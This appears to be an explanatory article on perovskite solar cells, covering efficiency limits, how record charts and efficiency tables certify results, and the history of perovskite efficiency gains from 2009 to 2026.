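# Perovskite solar cells and the record efficiency chart: fast new technologies, smooth frontiers, and what they suggest about AI

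## How solar cell efficiency is defined and what limits it

A perovskite solar cell absorbs light with a layer of metal halide perovskite, a crystal that chemists can make cheaply from lead or tin salts. The first such cells, in 2009, converted 3.8 percent of the sunlight falling on them into electricity. By mid-2026 the best converted 28.0 percent, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR, long known as NREL) plots the best confirmed laboratory cells of each kind since 1976 on its *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart*. Perovskites have improved faster than any other type of cell on the chart, but some other type has been ahead of them in every year of their rise. People who study the pace of AI are interested in this history because they want to know whether new methods usually start far behind and improve fast,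 or whether a new method can also start well ahead of everything before it.

A solar cell's efficiency is the percentage of the incoming sunlight's power that it converts into electrical power. Physics limits this percentage, and the limit is much higher for some kinds of cell than for others.

### From light to current

Every solar cell is built around a semiconductor, a material in which electrons can occupy two groups of energy levels separated by a gap. The lower group, the valence band, is full of electrons, and the upper one, the conduction band, is almost empty. The size of the gap, called the band gap, is the least energy a photon (a particle of light) needs to free an electron. Physicists measure it in electronvolts (eV), where one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. Silicon has a band gap of about 1.1 eV. The photons in sunlight range from well under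 1 eV in the infrared to more than 3 eV in the violet and ultraviolet, so no single band gap suits them all.

*Solar Energy Conversion and the Shockley-Queisser Model, a Guide for the Perplexed* (Guillemoles, Kirchartz and colleagues, 2019) divides the process into an optical, a thermal and an electronic stage. A photon with enough energy lifts an electron into the conduction band and leaves behind a vacancy, called a hole, that moves through the crystal like a positive charge. In less than a trillionth of a second, the pair loses any energy it had above the band gap, which slightly warms the crystal. Over the following nanoseconds to microseconds, the electron and hole either leave through separate contacts, driving a current through the outside circuit, or meet again and cancel out, which is called recombination. Much of the work of improving a cell goes into preventing recombination.

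A solar cell needs some asymmetry to extract the charges, so that one contact takes only electrons and the other only holes. Silicon cells traditionally get this asymmetry from a p-n junction, the boundary between two regions with different impurities, but Guillemoles and colleagues point out that an efficient cell does not need one. Any cell with one light-absorbing semiconductor is still called a "single-junction cell", even if it has no p-n junction.

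### Perovskites and their rivals

Perovskite was originally the name of a mineral, calcium titanate. The name now covers any crystal with the same arrangement of atoms and the general formula ABX₃. In the metal halide perovskites used in solar cells, A is a large positive ion, B is lead or tin, and X is a halide such as iodide or bromide. The classic composition is methylammonium lead iodide, CH₃NH₃PbI₃. Each lead ion sits inside an octahedron of six iodide ions, neighbouring octahedra share their corners, and the methylammonium ions occupy the spaces in between.

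Chemists can swap ions in a perovskite without losing its structure, and doing so changes the band gap. Replacing some of the iodide with bromide, for instance, widens it. Perovskites therefore have no single band gap, though 1.57 eV is typical for a good cell. *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025), a six-monthly register of confirmed results, lists that value for a 24.2 percent efficient cell that a Korean institute made in 2019.

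Four older families share the record chart with perovskites. Most panels on roofs and in solar farms use wafers of crystalline silicon. Gallium arsenide gives the most efficient cells with a single absorber, but it is far more expensive than silicon, so it is mostly used in space and the laboratory. Thin-film cells, chiefly cadmium telluride and copper indium gallium selenide (CIGS), have an absorber only a few micrometres thick on glass or another cheap support. III-V multijunction cells stack several compounds of elements from the third and fifth main groups of the periodic table, such as gallium and arsenic, and power most satellites.

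### Voltage, current and fill factor

Test laboratories obtain the efficiency of a cell by shining a standard light on it and recording how the current changes with the voltage. Two points on that curve are easy to define. The open-circuit voltage is the voltage across the illuminated cell when no current flows. The short-circuit current density is the current per square centimetre when the voltage is zero. The cell delivers no power at either point, since power is voltage times current, and the best operating point lies somewhere between them. The fill factor is the power at this best point as a fraction of the product of open-circuit voltage and short-circuit current density. From these follows the formula:

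efficiency = (open-circuit voltage × short-circuit current density × fill factor) ÷ incoming power density

TU Delft's textbook chapter *Solar Cell Parameters and Equivalent Circuit* gives the standard test conditions as incoming light of 1,000 watts per square metre, with a spectrum close to AM1.5, and a cell temperature of 25 °C. The AM1.5 spectrum imitates sunlight that has passed through the atmosphere at a slant. The incoming power equals 100 milliwatts per square centimetre, which makes the arithmetic easy.

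A group led from Soochow University had a perovskite cell of about one square centimetre measured in March 2025. Green and colleagues list its open-circuit voltage as 1.203 volts, its short-circuit current density as 27.13 milliamperes per square centimetre and its fill factor as 82.3 percent. Multiplying the voltage by the current density gives 32.6 milliwatts per square centimetre, and multiplying that by the fill factor gives 26.9. The incoming light supplied 100 milliwatts per square centimetre, so the efficiency is 26.9 percent. The stated uncertainty is 0.8 percentage points either way, which is larger than a record gain of a tenth of a point.

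The same calculation works for any cell, but the inputs vary a good deal. The values below come from the same 2025 tables, and newer cells have since surpassed some of them.

| Cell | Open-circuit voltage (V) | Short-circuit current density (mA/cm²) | Fill factor (%) | Efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perovskite | 1.203 | 27.13 | 82.3 | 26.9 |
| Crystalline silicon | 0.745 | 42.64 | 87.5 | 27.8 |
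| Gallium arsenide | 1.127 | 29.78 | 86.7 | 29.1 |
| Perovskite on silicon | 1.997 | 21.08 | 82.8 | 34.85 |
| Five-junction III-V | 4.767 | 9.56 | 85.2 | 38.8 |

The silicon cell produces over 50 percent more current than the perovskite cell, but at little more than 60 percent of the voltage. Most of this difference comes from silicon's narrower band gap. A narrower gap lets a material use more of the photons in sunlight, but each electron comes out with less energy.

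### The single-junction limit

Shockley and Queisser (1961), in *Detailed Balance Limit of Efficiency of p-n Junction Solar Cells*, were the first to derive the best compromise in that trade-off from basic thermodynamics. They imagined a cell free of every avoidable defect, which still loses most of the energy that reaches it. The cell absorbs all photons above the band gap and none below, every absorbed photon frees exactly one electron, and the contacts collect charges without resistance.

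Photons with less energy than the band gap pass straight through the cell, while those with more energy free an electron but lose the surplus as heat. In a cell with a gap of 1.57 eV, an infrared photon of 1.2 eV contributes nothing. A green photon of 2.3 eV contributes 1.57 eV, and the remaining 0.73 eV becomes heat. Widening the gap reduces the heat loss but lets more photons pass through, and narrowing it does the reverse.

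Recombination takes a further share, and the reason it is unavoidable is less obvious. The argument rests on the principle of detailed balance, which holds that in thermal equilibrium every microscopic process runs at the same rate as its reverse. A cell in a dark room absorbs a trickle of thermal radiation from the walls. To stay in equilibrium it must emit just as much, and it does so when electrons and holes recombine and give off photons. A material that can absorb light can therefore also emit it, and no improvement in manufacture will change that. When the cell is in the sun and a voltage builds up across it, this emission grows exponentially with the voltage. In symbols, the current density J that the cell delivers at voltage V is

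J = Jsc − J₀ × (exp(qV/kT) − 1)

where Jsc is the short-circuit current density, J₀ is a constant that measures how readily charges recombine, and kT/q is a voltage set by temperature, about 0.026 volts at room temperature. At open circuit the current is zero, and solving for the voltage gives

Voc = (kT/q) × ln(Jsc/J₀ + 1)

The open-circuit voltage thus stays below the band gap even in a perfect cell. To deliver current, the cell must operate at a still lower voltage, so that charges leave faster than they recombine, and this difference also turns into heat. The perovskite cell in the tables with a 1.57 eV band gap has an open-circuit voltage of 1.19 volts, so at most 1.19 eV of the green photon's 2.3 eV, roughly half, could become electrical work.

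Adding up these losses for every possible gap gives an efficiency curve with a broad peak. In 1961, Shockley and Queisser treated the sun as a blackbody at 6,000 kelvin and found a maximum of 30 percent, at a gap of 1.1 eV. *Compositional and Interface Engineering of Hybrid Metal Halide Perovskite Thin Films* (2024) gives a maximum of 33.7 percent at 1.34 eV for the AM1.5 spectrum. Some later accounts, including *Photo-physics of Hybrid Metal Halide Perovskite Semiconductor Thin Films* (2023), make the harmless mistake of crediting the 33.7 percent figure to the 1961 paper.

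According to *Theoretical Limits of Photovoltaics Efficiency and Possible Improvements by Intuitive Approaches* (2014), any band gap between 0.91 and 1.57 eV allows an efficiency of about 30 percent. A typical perovskite has a gap at the upper edge of this range, so its limit is closer to 30 percent than to the maximum of 33.7 percent. The trade outlet PVTIME's *27.87%! SolaEon Smashes Single-Junction Perovskite Efficiency Record* gives a limit of around 33 percent for perovskites and 29.43 percent for crystalline silicon. The perovskite figure is right only for a composition with a gap near the optimum. The silicon figure is lower than the simple theory allows for a gap of 1.1 eV because silicon also undergoes Auger recombination, in which an electron passes its energy to another charge instead of emitting light. This process occurs even in a perfect crystal.

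In real cells, electrons and holes also recombine at defects without emitting light. One can measure this loss by driving a current through the cell so that it glows and counting the photons that come out. Guillemoles and colleagues put the share of recombination that yields an escaping photon at 20 percent for the record gallium arsenide cells, about 5 percent for lead halide perovskites, and 1 percent or less for many others, including silicon. Each tenfold drop below 100 percent lowers the open-circuit voltage by about 60 millivolts. By that rule, the perovskites of 2019 were losing about 80 millivolts to defects and silicon at least 120, even though perovskites had been used in solar cells for only ten years.

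### Why tandems and concentrators can go higher

The single-junction limit applies to a cell with one absorber in ordinary sunlight, and engineers can change both conditions. A tandem cell stacks two or more absorbers, with the widest-gap absorber on top. In a perovskite-on-silicon tandem, the perovskite absorbs the higher-energy photons and lets the rest through to the silicon. The green photon of 2.3 eV would lose 1.2 eV as heat in silicon, but loses only about 0.7 eV in a perovskite with a gap of 1.6 eV. The infrared photon of 1.2 eV, which the perovskite cannot absorb, frees an electron in the silicon.

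Most record tandems have only two terminals, so the same current flows through both layers and their voltages add. In the table, the perovskite-on-silicon cell delivers 21.08 milliamperes per square centimetre, almost exactly half of what the silicon cell produces alone, because the two layers divide the same photons between them. Its voltage of 1.997 volts is slightly more than the combined voltage of the separate perovskite and silicon cells. The layer that generates less current limits the other, so the designer has to match the two currents by adjusting band gaps and thicknesses. The adjustable band gap of perovskites makes this easier.

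*Tabulated Values of the Shockley–Queisser Limit for Tandem Solar Cells*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, gives an efficiency limit of 45 percent for two absorbers in series, with band gaps of 1.60 and 0.95 eV, and 51.19 percent for three. Silicon's band gap is wider than the ideal for the bottom layer, which lowers the limit slightly. pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) gives a theoretical limit of up to 43 percent for perovskite on silicon. Each further layer adds less efficiency than the one before and makes the cell harder to build.

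Concentrator cells use lenses or mirrors to focus sunlight onto a small cell, which raises the efficiency because voltage increases with the logarithm of light intensity. Doubling the light doubles the current, but it also doubles the incoming power, so the extra current alone doesn't change the efficiency. The gain comes from the voltage, which rises by about 0.026 volts times the natural logarithm of the concentration, or roughly 0.11 volts at 61 times normal sunlight. For a gallium arsenide cell with an open-circuit voltage of 1.127 volts, that should raise the efficiency from 29.1 to just under 32 percent.

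The best gallium arsenide cell that Green and colleagues list at this concentration reached 30.8 percent, with an uncertainty of 1.9 points. Because of that uncertainty, and because this is a different device from the 29.1 percent cell, the comparison shows only that the gain is modest. Strong light also heats a cell, and large currents lose energy in its resistance, so concentrating the light further eventually stops helping.

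Concentrating sunlight raises the voltage of every layer in a stack of absorbers, which is why III-V multijunction cells under concentrated light have the highest efficiencies of any solar cells. The best in the 2025 tables, a four-junction cell at 665 times normal sunlight, converts 47.6 percent of the light's energy into electricity. In ordinary sunlight, an ideal perovskite cell with one absorber and the best possible band gap would be about 14 percentage points less efficient.

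## What counts as a record, and what the chart leaves out of view

The highest point on the *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart* is a four-junction cell that converts 47.6 percent of concentrated sunlight into electricity. Perovskite cells are about 20 percentage points lower. An accredited laboratory checked every result before it went on the chart, but the laboratories measured the cells in different light and over very different areas. For perovskites, these differences in measurement can change a result as much as several years of progress can.

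### The chart and its rules

The chart is one large graph, with the years since 1976 along the bottom and efficiency up the side. When a group beats the best confirmed result for its type of cell, the laboratory's staff add a point, and a flag at the right-hand edge gives the current record for each type. NLR sorts the points into some 28 subcategories. A new entry has to meet four conditions:

- An independent, recognised test laboratory has confirmed the result.
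- The light matches a standard reference spectrum, with one version for ordinary cells and another for concentrators.
- The cell is at 25 °C.
- The efficiency refers to the cell's total area or to an area that an aperture defines.

The staff also decide how to group the cells, and they have changed the grouping at least once. Until 2024, tandems of perovskite on silicon appeared under "Emerging PV", next to the cells with only a perovskite absorber. According to pv magazine's *NREL interactive chart of solar cell efficiency now including hybrid tandems* (2024), the laboratory then moved them to a new family, Hybrid Tandems, for cells that combine two different materials. Tandems of two perovskite layers stayed under "Emerging PV". The change makes the chart easier to read, since a perovskite-on-silicon tandem gets much of its efficiency from the silicon.

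For most of the chart's history, readers saw only the points. Kopidakis (2022), in *Full Record of PV Cell Efficiency Data Now Publicly Available*, announced a spreadsheet with the voltage, current, fill factor, area and structure of the plotted cells. The spreadsheet has gaps, and NLR's *Interactive Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart* comes with a warning that points without attached data may be inaccurate.

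### The Efficiency Tables

The other main register is the *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables*. Martin Green, of the University of New South Wales, and Keith Emery, who tested cells at NREL, published the first edition in 1993, and Green's group has published two a year since. Each edition lists the best confirmed result in every class, with its uncertainty, the cell's area, the test centre and the date. The tables appeared in the journal *Progress in Photovoltaics* through *Version 67* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2026). Version 68, the newest, is in the July 2026 issue of *Joule*, and the next is due in January.

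The two registers can disagree about the current record. The chart's revision of 19 March 2026, NLR's *Best Research-Cell Efficiencies* (2026), lists perovskites at 27.3 percent, while version 68 of the tables lists a cell from Hainan University at 28.0 percent. The chart revision is about four months older, which may fully explain the gap. The registers also have a lasting difference in their rules on cell size. To hold a class record in the tables, a cell measured in ordinary sunlight needs an area of at least 1 cm². Smaller cells can enter only as "notable exceptions", for which version 66 introduced a minimum of 0.05 cm². The chart's published conditions include no minimum size.

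The table below shows the effect by comparing the 2025 results that Green and colleagues list in version 66 with the March 2026 chart. Dye-sensitised cells, in the last row, absorb light with a dye on porous titanium dioxide.

| Cell | Best cell of at least 1 cm² (%) | Best smaller cell (%) | Area of smaller cell (cm²) | Chart, March 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perovskite | 26.9 | 27.3 | 0.107 | 27.3 |
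| Perovskite on perovskite | 28.2 | 30.1 | 0.049 | 30.1 |
| CIGS | 23.35 | 23.6 | 0.899 | 23.6 |
| Cadmium telluride | 21.0 | 23.1 | 0.451 | 23.1 |
| Dye-sensitised | 11.9 | 13.0 | 0.116 | 13.0 |

In all five rows, the chart shows the figure for the smaller cell. In cadmium telluride, most of the two-percentage-point gap between the smaller and larger cells could be ten years of progress that nobody had certified at 1 cm², because the larger cell dates from 2014 and the smaller one from 2024.

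### What certification involves

To certify a record, a research group sends its cell to a test centre, which measures the area, the light and the electrical output with calibrated equipment. According to NREL's *Solar Cell Efficiency Table Guide*, the major test centres compare their measurements every few years, and the uncertainty printed beside a result depends partly on how closely those measurements agree.

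Only a few laboratories used to be trusted to measure records. Space War's *Claims for solar cell efficiency put to test at NREL*, an older feature about Emery's work, describes him vouching for a single commercial laboratory, Newport in California, which he had helped to set up. When Newport measured a possible record, he went through a list of questions with its staff before adding the result to the chart. More laboratories are trusted now, including NPVM, a Chinese national test centre that measured both of the single-junction perovskite cells in the table above.

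Some of the best cells come from institutes that are also test centres. The Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany both made and measured the 47.6 percent cell, and NREL did the same with the 39.5 percent cell that leads in ordinary sunlight. Green and colleagues mark such results as "not measured at an external laboratory". The highest points therefore meet the chart's requirement for independent measurement less fully than most of the others, though there is no sign that the measurements are wrong.

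The reference light has changed too. A new standard spectrum, introduced in version 33 of the tables, moved most efficiencies by about 1 percent of their value, which is a quarter of a percentage point for a silicon cell near 25 percent. Nobody could remeasure every old device, so NREL multiplied many of the older silicon and CIGS values by 1.01 and the cadmium telluride values by 1.02, and left multijunction cells as they were. A small step in one of the older lines may therefore come from this correction rather than a better cell. Perovskite cells are too recent to be affected.

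Concentrator cells need a larger adjustment. A lens can focus only light straight from the sun, so the test centres leave out diffuse light from the rest of the sky when they calculate efficiency. Green and colleagues estimate that multiplying such a result by 0.8746 accounts for all the sunlight. The 47.6 percent cell then falls to 41.6 percent, much closer to the 39.5 percent of the best cell without a concentrator.

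### Area and masks

Efficiency is power per unit of area, so an error in the area directly affects the result. The Hainan cell has an area of 0.05 cm², equivalent to a square with sides of about 2.2 millimetres. Suppose the illuminated square is 0.05 millimetres wider and taller than the tester believes. The cell then collects about 4.5 percent more light than the calculation assumes, and the tester would measure a true efficiency of 28.0 percent as 29.3 percent. The same mistake would inflate the result by 1 percent of its value for a 1 cm² cell, and by less than a tenth of a percent for a 140 cm² silicon cell. Test centres typically keep the uncertainty in the area below 0.5 percent, which is one reason certified values are more trustworthy than a group's own.

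Small cells also have a physical advantage. Charges travel sideways through a thin transparent electrode to reach the metal contacts, and the further they go, the more energy they lose to resistance. A larger film is also more likely to contain a pinhole or an uneven patch. The two single-junction perovskite cells in the table can be compared fairly directly, because the same collaboration made both and NPVM measured them two months apart. The small cell has almost the same voltage as the large one and a slightly lower current, but its fill factor is higher, at 85.4 percent against 82.3, as one would expect from lower resistance.

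This pair is limited evidence because the efficiencies differ by only 0.4 percentage points, while their uncertainties are 0.6 and 0.8 points. The small cell's listed voltage, current and fill factor also multiply to 27.0 percent instead of the 27.3 percent given, a gap too large for rounding to explain.

Government research programmes usually set their efficiency targets for cells of 1 cm² or more. In *Solar cell efficiency tables (Version 63)*, Green, Dunlop and colleagues cite this as their reason for not counting two 0.05 cm² perovskite cells as outright records. Both cells had reached 26.1 percent efficiency, while the best 1 cm² perovskite cell had reached 25.2 percent.

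Testers also have to decide which part of the device counts. The registers allow three definitions:

- The total area is everything that would cast a shadow on a white background.
- The aperture area is the opening of a mask laid over the cell, with all the essential parts, including the metal lines that collect the current, inside the opening.
- The designated illumination area is also the opening of a mask, but major components may lie outside it.

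Green's group rejects a fourth definition, the active area, which counts only the part that absorbs light. It also rejects masks with several openings, because a lab could use them to cover the metal lines and count only the material between them.

A silicon cell loses fewer electrons and holes when a mask keeps its edges dark, because many of them recombine at the broken bonds where the crystal ends. In version 66, a silicon cell from the Chinese manufacturer LONGi has an efficiency of 27.8 percent with its edges masked, while the best cell without a mask reached 27.4 percent. Green and colleagues kept both entries because they consider the unmasked figure the actual efficiency and the masked one only a potential efficiency.

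By version 68 the two silicon figures had risen to 28.1 percent with a mask and 27.8 percent without one. They come from different LONGi cells, so the difference doesn't measure the mask's effect alone. Green told pv magazine that masking allows a fairer comparison with other technologies, which are routinely measured with masks and sometimes have to be. He said total area is the more sensible basis for comparing silicon cells with each other.

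The best perovskite cell, at 28.0 percent, is therefore just behind or just ahead of silicon, depending on which silicon figure is used. The masked one is the better match for a small laboratory cell, though the silicon cell is still more than 2,500 times larger than the perovskite one. pv magazine called the result "somewhat of a landmark" for perovskites, but Green pointed out that perovskite modules are still well behind silicon ones.

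### Hysteresis and steady-state measurement

Among the leading materials, only perovskites also have a problem with how measurements depend on time. When testers record a cell's current, they can sweep the voltage up from zero to the open-circuit voltage or back down. Both directions give the same curve for a silicon cell if the sweep is reasonably slow, but different curves for many perovskite cells, an effect known as hysteresis.

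The main cause is that some ions in a perovskite can move. Iodide ions hop into vacant places in the crystal, and when the voltage changes they drift for seconds or minutes before they settle. Their charge alters the electric field inside the cell, so the current at a given voltage depends partly on earlier voltages. A downward sweep starts at high voltage, where the ions tend to sit in positions that help the contacts collect charge. If the sweep is fast enough, the ions are still there when it passes the best operating point, and the cell appears more efficient than it would be in continuous use.

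Much of the difference is usually in the fill factor. For the 1 cm² perovskite cell in version 66, three extra points of fill factor would add about one point of efficiency. A group that published only its better sweep could gain that much without improving the cell.

Testers get around this by waiting. One method, called maximum power point tracking, holds the cell near its best operating point and keeps adjusting the voltage until the power stops changing. pv magazine's *UtmoLight, UNSW achieve 19.6% efficiency for 2.81 m² perovskite solar module* (2026) reports a stabilised result that Fraunhofer obtained this way. Another method replaces the continuous sweep with a few long steps. A footnote in version 63 of the tables describes a measurement at ten voltages, in which the testers waited at each until the current was changing by less than 0.07 percent per minute.

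The steady value can be well below the one in a paper's headline. For example, developers of a tandem with two perovskite layers reported an efficiency of 26.5 percent, but the Japanese test centre JET certified a steady-state value of 25.1 percent. Hysteresis may not explain all of this gap, since the two figures may come from different devices. The gap of 1.4 percentage points is twice the difference between the 27.3 percent on the March chart and the 28.0 percent in version 68.

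A steady output over several minutes doesn't show much about how a cell will perform after a month. The registers account for this with amorphous silicon, an older thin-film material that loses efficiency in its first weeks of sunlight. Record amorphous silicon cells went through 1,000 hours of light at 50 °C before the final measurement, and the chart's legend labels the category "stabilized". Perovskites have no such requirement, and editions of the chart from the mid-2010s labeled them "not stabilized". The March 2026 edition has dropped the label, but the footnotes in version 66 still describe the 26.9 percent cell's result as "initial performance" and state that nobody had investigated the stability of the 27.3 percent cell.

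### The best of many attempts

A record measurement, however accurate, describes only one cell. Each record series shows the highest efficiency certified up to each date, so it never falls unless a value is corrected. If the average laboratory made worse cells one year than the year before, the series could still rise, and at worst it would stay flat.

The record also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a process makes cells whose efficiencies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the best of 10 cells will be 1.5 points above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.5 points above, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 points above. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 therefore raises the expected record by 0.7 points without any improvement in the process. That happens to equal the step from 27.3 to 28.0 percent.

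New records would also keep arriving for a while even if every cell came from the same process. The second cell would have a one in two chance of beating the first, the third would have a one in three chance of being the best so far, and so on. The expected number of records after n cells is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, or roughly the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58. After 1,000 cells that is between seven and eight, counting the first cell.

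Luck of this kind can't explain the rise of perovskites as a whole. No plausible number of attempts with the cells of 2009 would have produced the climb of about 24 points, from 3.8 to 28.0 percent, so the typical cell must have improved greatly. Chance matters much more for the small steps near the top of the line.

Measurement error adds to the effect of chance. If several groups have equally good cells, the one with the largest upward measurement error sets the record. Record values are therefore slightly too high on average, even when every test centre is careful and unbiased.

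The Perovskite Database gives an idea of how many cells the chart leaves out. Jacobsson and colleagues compiled it from results in published papers, and it covers about 42,000 devices. The perovskite line on the March 2026 chart has fewer than twenty labelled records, less than one for every 2,000 devices in the database. If 42,000 cells came from the single process imagined above, the best would be about 4.2 points above the average.

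The devices in the database came from many laboratories with different recipes and levels of skill, over years in which the methods improved, so their efficiencies vary much more than those of cells made by one process. Published devices also tend to be better than typical ones, because groups tend to report the cells that worked and feature the best of a batch. The average cell made in a laboratory is probably less efficient than the average in the database, and even further below the line on the chart.

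## How perovskite cells rose from 3.8 to 28 percent

The perovskite record rose by 24 percentage points between 2009 and 2026, and about three quarters of that gain came in the first seven years. Park (2016), in *Methodologies for high efficiency perovskite solar cells*, dates the discovery of metal halide perovskites with organic ions to 1978, but researchers before 2009 were mostly interested in their electrical properties.

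| Date | Group | Efficiency (%) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kojima, Miyasaka and colleagues | 3.8 | Perovskite instead of dye in a liquid cell |
| 2011 | Im, Park and colleagues | 6.5 | Denser perovskite coating |
| August 2012 | Kim, Park and colleagues | 9.7 | Solid in place of the liquid |
| October 2012 | Lee, Snaith and colleagues | 10.9 | Inert scaffold |
| 2013 | EPFL | 14.1 | Two-step deposition |
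| December 2013 | KRICT | 16.2 | Solvent engineering |
| 2014 | KRICT | 20.1 | Slower crystal growth, new composition |
| March 2016 | KRICT and UNIST | 22.1 | Mixed compositions, fewer defects |
| January 2019 | KRICT | 24.2 | Surface passivation, better contacts |
| 2023 | USTC; Northwestern and Toronto | 26.1 | Thinner contacts, better surfaces |
| May 2025 | Soochow, UNSW and Baima Lake | 27.3 | Further refinement of film and contacts |
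| 2026 | Hainan University | 28.0 | Further refinement of film and contacts |

EPFL is the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, KRICT and UNIST are Korean institutes, and USTC is the University of Science and Technology of China. The first four groups measured their cells themselves, and independent test centres certified the later results. The table leaves out some smaller steps on NLR's chart, including records set by UNIST alone and by the Institute of Semiconductors in Beijing.

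Seven of these cells have published values for all three terms of the efficiency formula. The first four rows come from the groups' own papers and the last three from Green and colleagues.

| Cell | Open-circuit voltage (V) | Short-circuit current density (mA/cm²) | Fill factor (%) | Efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kojima, 2009 | 0.61 | 11.0 | 57 | 3.8 |
| Im, 2011 | 0.706 | 15.8 | 59 | 6.5 |
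| Kim, 2012 | 0.888 | 17.6 | 62 | 9.7 |
| Lee, 2012 | 0.98 | 17.8 | 63 | 10.9 |
| KRICT, 2013 | 1.109 | 19.65 | 74.2 | 16.2 |
| KRICT, 2019 | 1.195 | 24.16 | 84.0 | 24.2 |
| Soochow, 2025 | 1.200 | 26.34 | 85.4 | 27.3 |

From the first row to the last, the current rose 2.4-fold, the voltage nearly doubled and the fill factor rose by half. The three improved at different times because each change to the cell removed a different loss.

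### From dye to semiconductor

Kojima and Miyasaka's group in Japan started from a dye-sensitised cell, which contains porous titanium dioxide coated with dye. When the dye absorbs a photon, it passes an electron to the titanium dioxide, which carries it to one contact. A liquid electrolyte containing iodide then gives the dye a new electron. The group replaced the dye with tiny crystals of methylammonium lead iodide and kept the rest of the design.

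Their cell had two obvious faults. Its coating solution contained only 8 percent perovskite ingredients by weight, which left much of the titanium dioxide bare, so a lot of light passed through unabsorbed. The electrolyte also dissolved the perovskite, so the cell soon failed. *Band-like Carriers in a Soft, Anharmonic Lattice* (2026), a review of the physics of these materials, notes that the 2009 paper drew little attention for three years.

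In 2011, Im, Park and their colleagues in Korea dealt with the bare surface by raising the concentration of the solution to 40 percent. According to Park, this made even a titanium dioxide film of 3 to 4 micrometres look dark. The current rose by 44 percent, which accounted for most of the gain in efficiency. The group also found that the perovskite absorbed light about ten times as strongly as N719, a standard ruthenium dye. But their cell still contained the liquid and still degraded quickly.

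Kim, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Lead Iodide Perovskite Sensitized All-Solid-State Submicron Thin Film Mesoscopic Solar Cell*, replaced the electrolyte with spiro-MeOTAD, a solid organic material that conducts holes. Other groups had already used it with dyes, but solids do not easily fill the pores of a thick film. The perovskite absorbs light so strongly that a film 0.6 micrometres thick was enough, and the hole conductor could fill its pores completely.

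The new cell lasted far longer. Its efficiency held up for 500 hours of storage in air without a protective covering, and rose by about 14 percent of its starting value in the first 200 hours. But storage is much easier on a cell than continuous operation in sunlight.

Most of the efficiency gain came from the voltage, which was 26 percent higher than in Im's cell. An electron loses energy when it passes from the iodide in the electrolyte to the perovskite, and it loses less when it comes from spiro-MeOTAD, whose energy level is closer to the perovskite's. The thin film also helped keep the voltage high. When Kim and colleagues compared films from 0.6 to 1.4 micrometres thick, the current hardly changed, but the voltage fell from about 920 to 850 millivolts as the thickness increased. A thicker porous film has more internal surface where electrons and holes can recombine, and this raises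 the constant J₀ in the voltage formula.

Two months later, Lee, Snaith and their colleagues at Oxford reported a cell in which the porous layer was aluminium oxide, whose conduction band lies at too high an energy to accept electrons from the perovskite. The cell still reached 10.9 percent efficiency, with about the same current as Kim's cell and a voltage 10 percent higher. It would have produced almost no current if the perovskite, like a dye, had needed another material to carry its electrons away. The electrons were travelling through the perovskite itself, so they didn't lose energy by dropping into titanium dioxide.

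Kim's paper contains a similar hint. The group fired very short laser pulses at perovskite on titanium dioxide and on aluminium oxide, and measured how the excited state decayed over the next nanosecond. They found no major difference between the two, so they had no sign that electrons were moving into the titanium dioxide on that timescale. They still called their cell sensitised. After Lee's result, it made more sense to treat the perovskite as a semiconductor and build cells around a continuous film of it.

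### Absorption, diffusion length and defects

A thin-film cell needs an absorber thick enough to catch the light but thin enough for the charges to cross it before they recombine. Perovskites make this fairly easy, because they absorb strongly and their charges travel far.

In one pass, a film absorbs a fraction 1 − exp(−αd) of the light that enters it, where d is its thickness and α is its absorption coefficient. For methylammonium lead iodide, Park collects measurements of α that range from 25,000 to 89,000 per centimetre for orange-red light (620 nanometres). At those values, a film half a micrometre thick absorbs between 71 and 99 percent of that light in one pass. If the metal contact at the back reflects the rest for a second pass, the lower figure rises to 92 percent. A silicon wafer, by comparison, is usually more than 100 micrometres thick.

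When a perovskite absorbs light, the resulting electron and hole also separate easily. In dyes and most organic absorbers, they attract each other so strongly that the cell needs an interface between two materials to pull them apart. Park's table lists the binding energy in lead iodide perovskites as 10 to 12 thousandths of an electronvolt. Those values come from cold samples, but they are well below the thermal energy at room temperature, about 26 thousandths, so most pairs separate on their own.

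The charges then have to reach the contacts. The diffusion length L is the typical distance a charge wanders before it recombines, and it follows from

L = √(D × τ)

where D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly the charge spreads, and τ is its lifetime. In October 2013, two groups published measurements side by side in *Science*. Both excited a perovskite film with a laser pulse and timed how fast its glow faded, with and without a neighbouring layer that takes up electrons or holes. A charge that has left the film can't contribute to the glow, so the extra speed of the fading reveals how fast charges diffuse.

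Xing and colleagues found diffusion lengths of around 100 nanometres in plain methylammonium lead iodide. Stranks and colleagues found more than one micrometre, about twice the thickness of a typical absorber, in a film made with some chloride. Their result explained why Lee's cell worked so well, but the shorter figure was puzzling because plain iodide cells with films much thicker than 100 nanometres also collected charges efficiently.

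Later work suggests that the shorter figure was not a property of the material. *Direct Observation of Long Electron-Hole Diffusion Distance in CH3NH3PbI3 Perovskite Thin Film* (2015) reports similar fading measurements on plain iodide films of several thicknesses and finds a diffusion length on the scale of micrometres. Gao (2016), in *Imaging the Long Transport Lengths of Photo-generated Carriers in Oriented Perovskite Films*, used a more direct method, moving a small spot of light away from a contact and recording how the current declined. The electrons had a diffusion length of about 10 micrometres. The longest figure for single crystals is higher still, at more than 175 micrometres, from a 2015 measurement cited in *Long photoexcited carrier lifetime in a stable and earth-abundant zinc polyphosphide* (2026). Such lengths add little current in a cell with a half-micrometre film, but a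 long lifetime also means less recombination and therefore a higher voltage.

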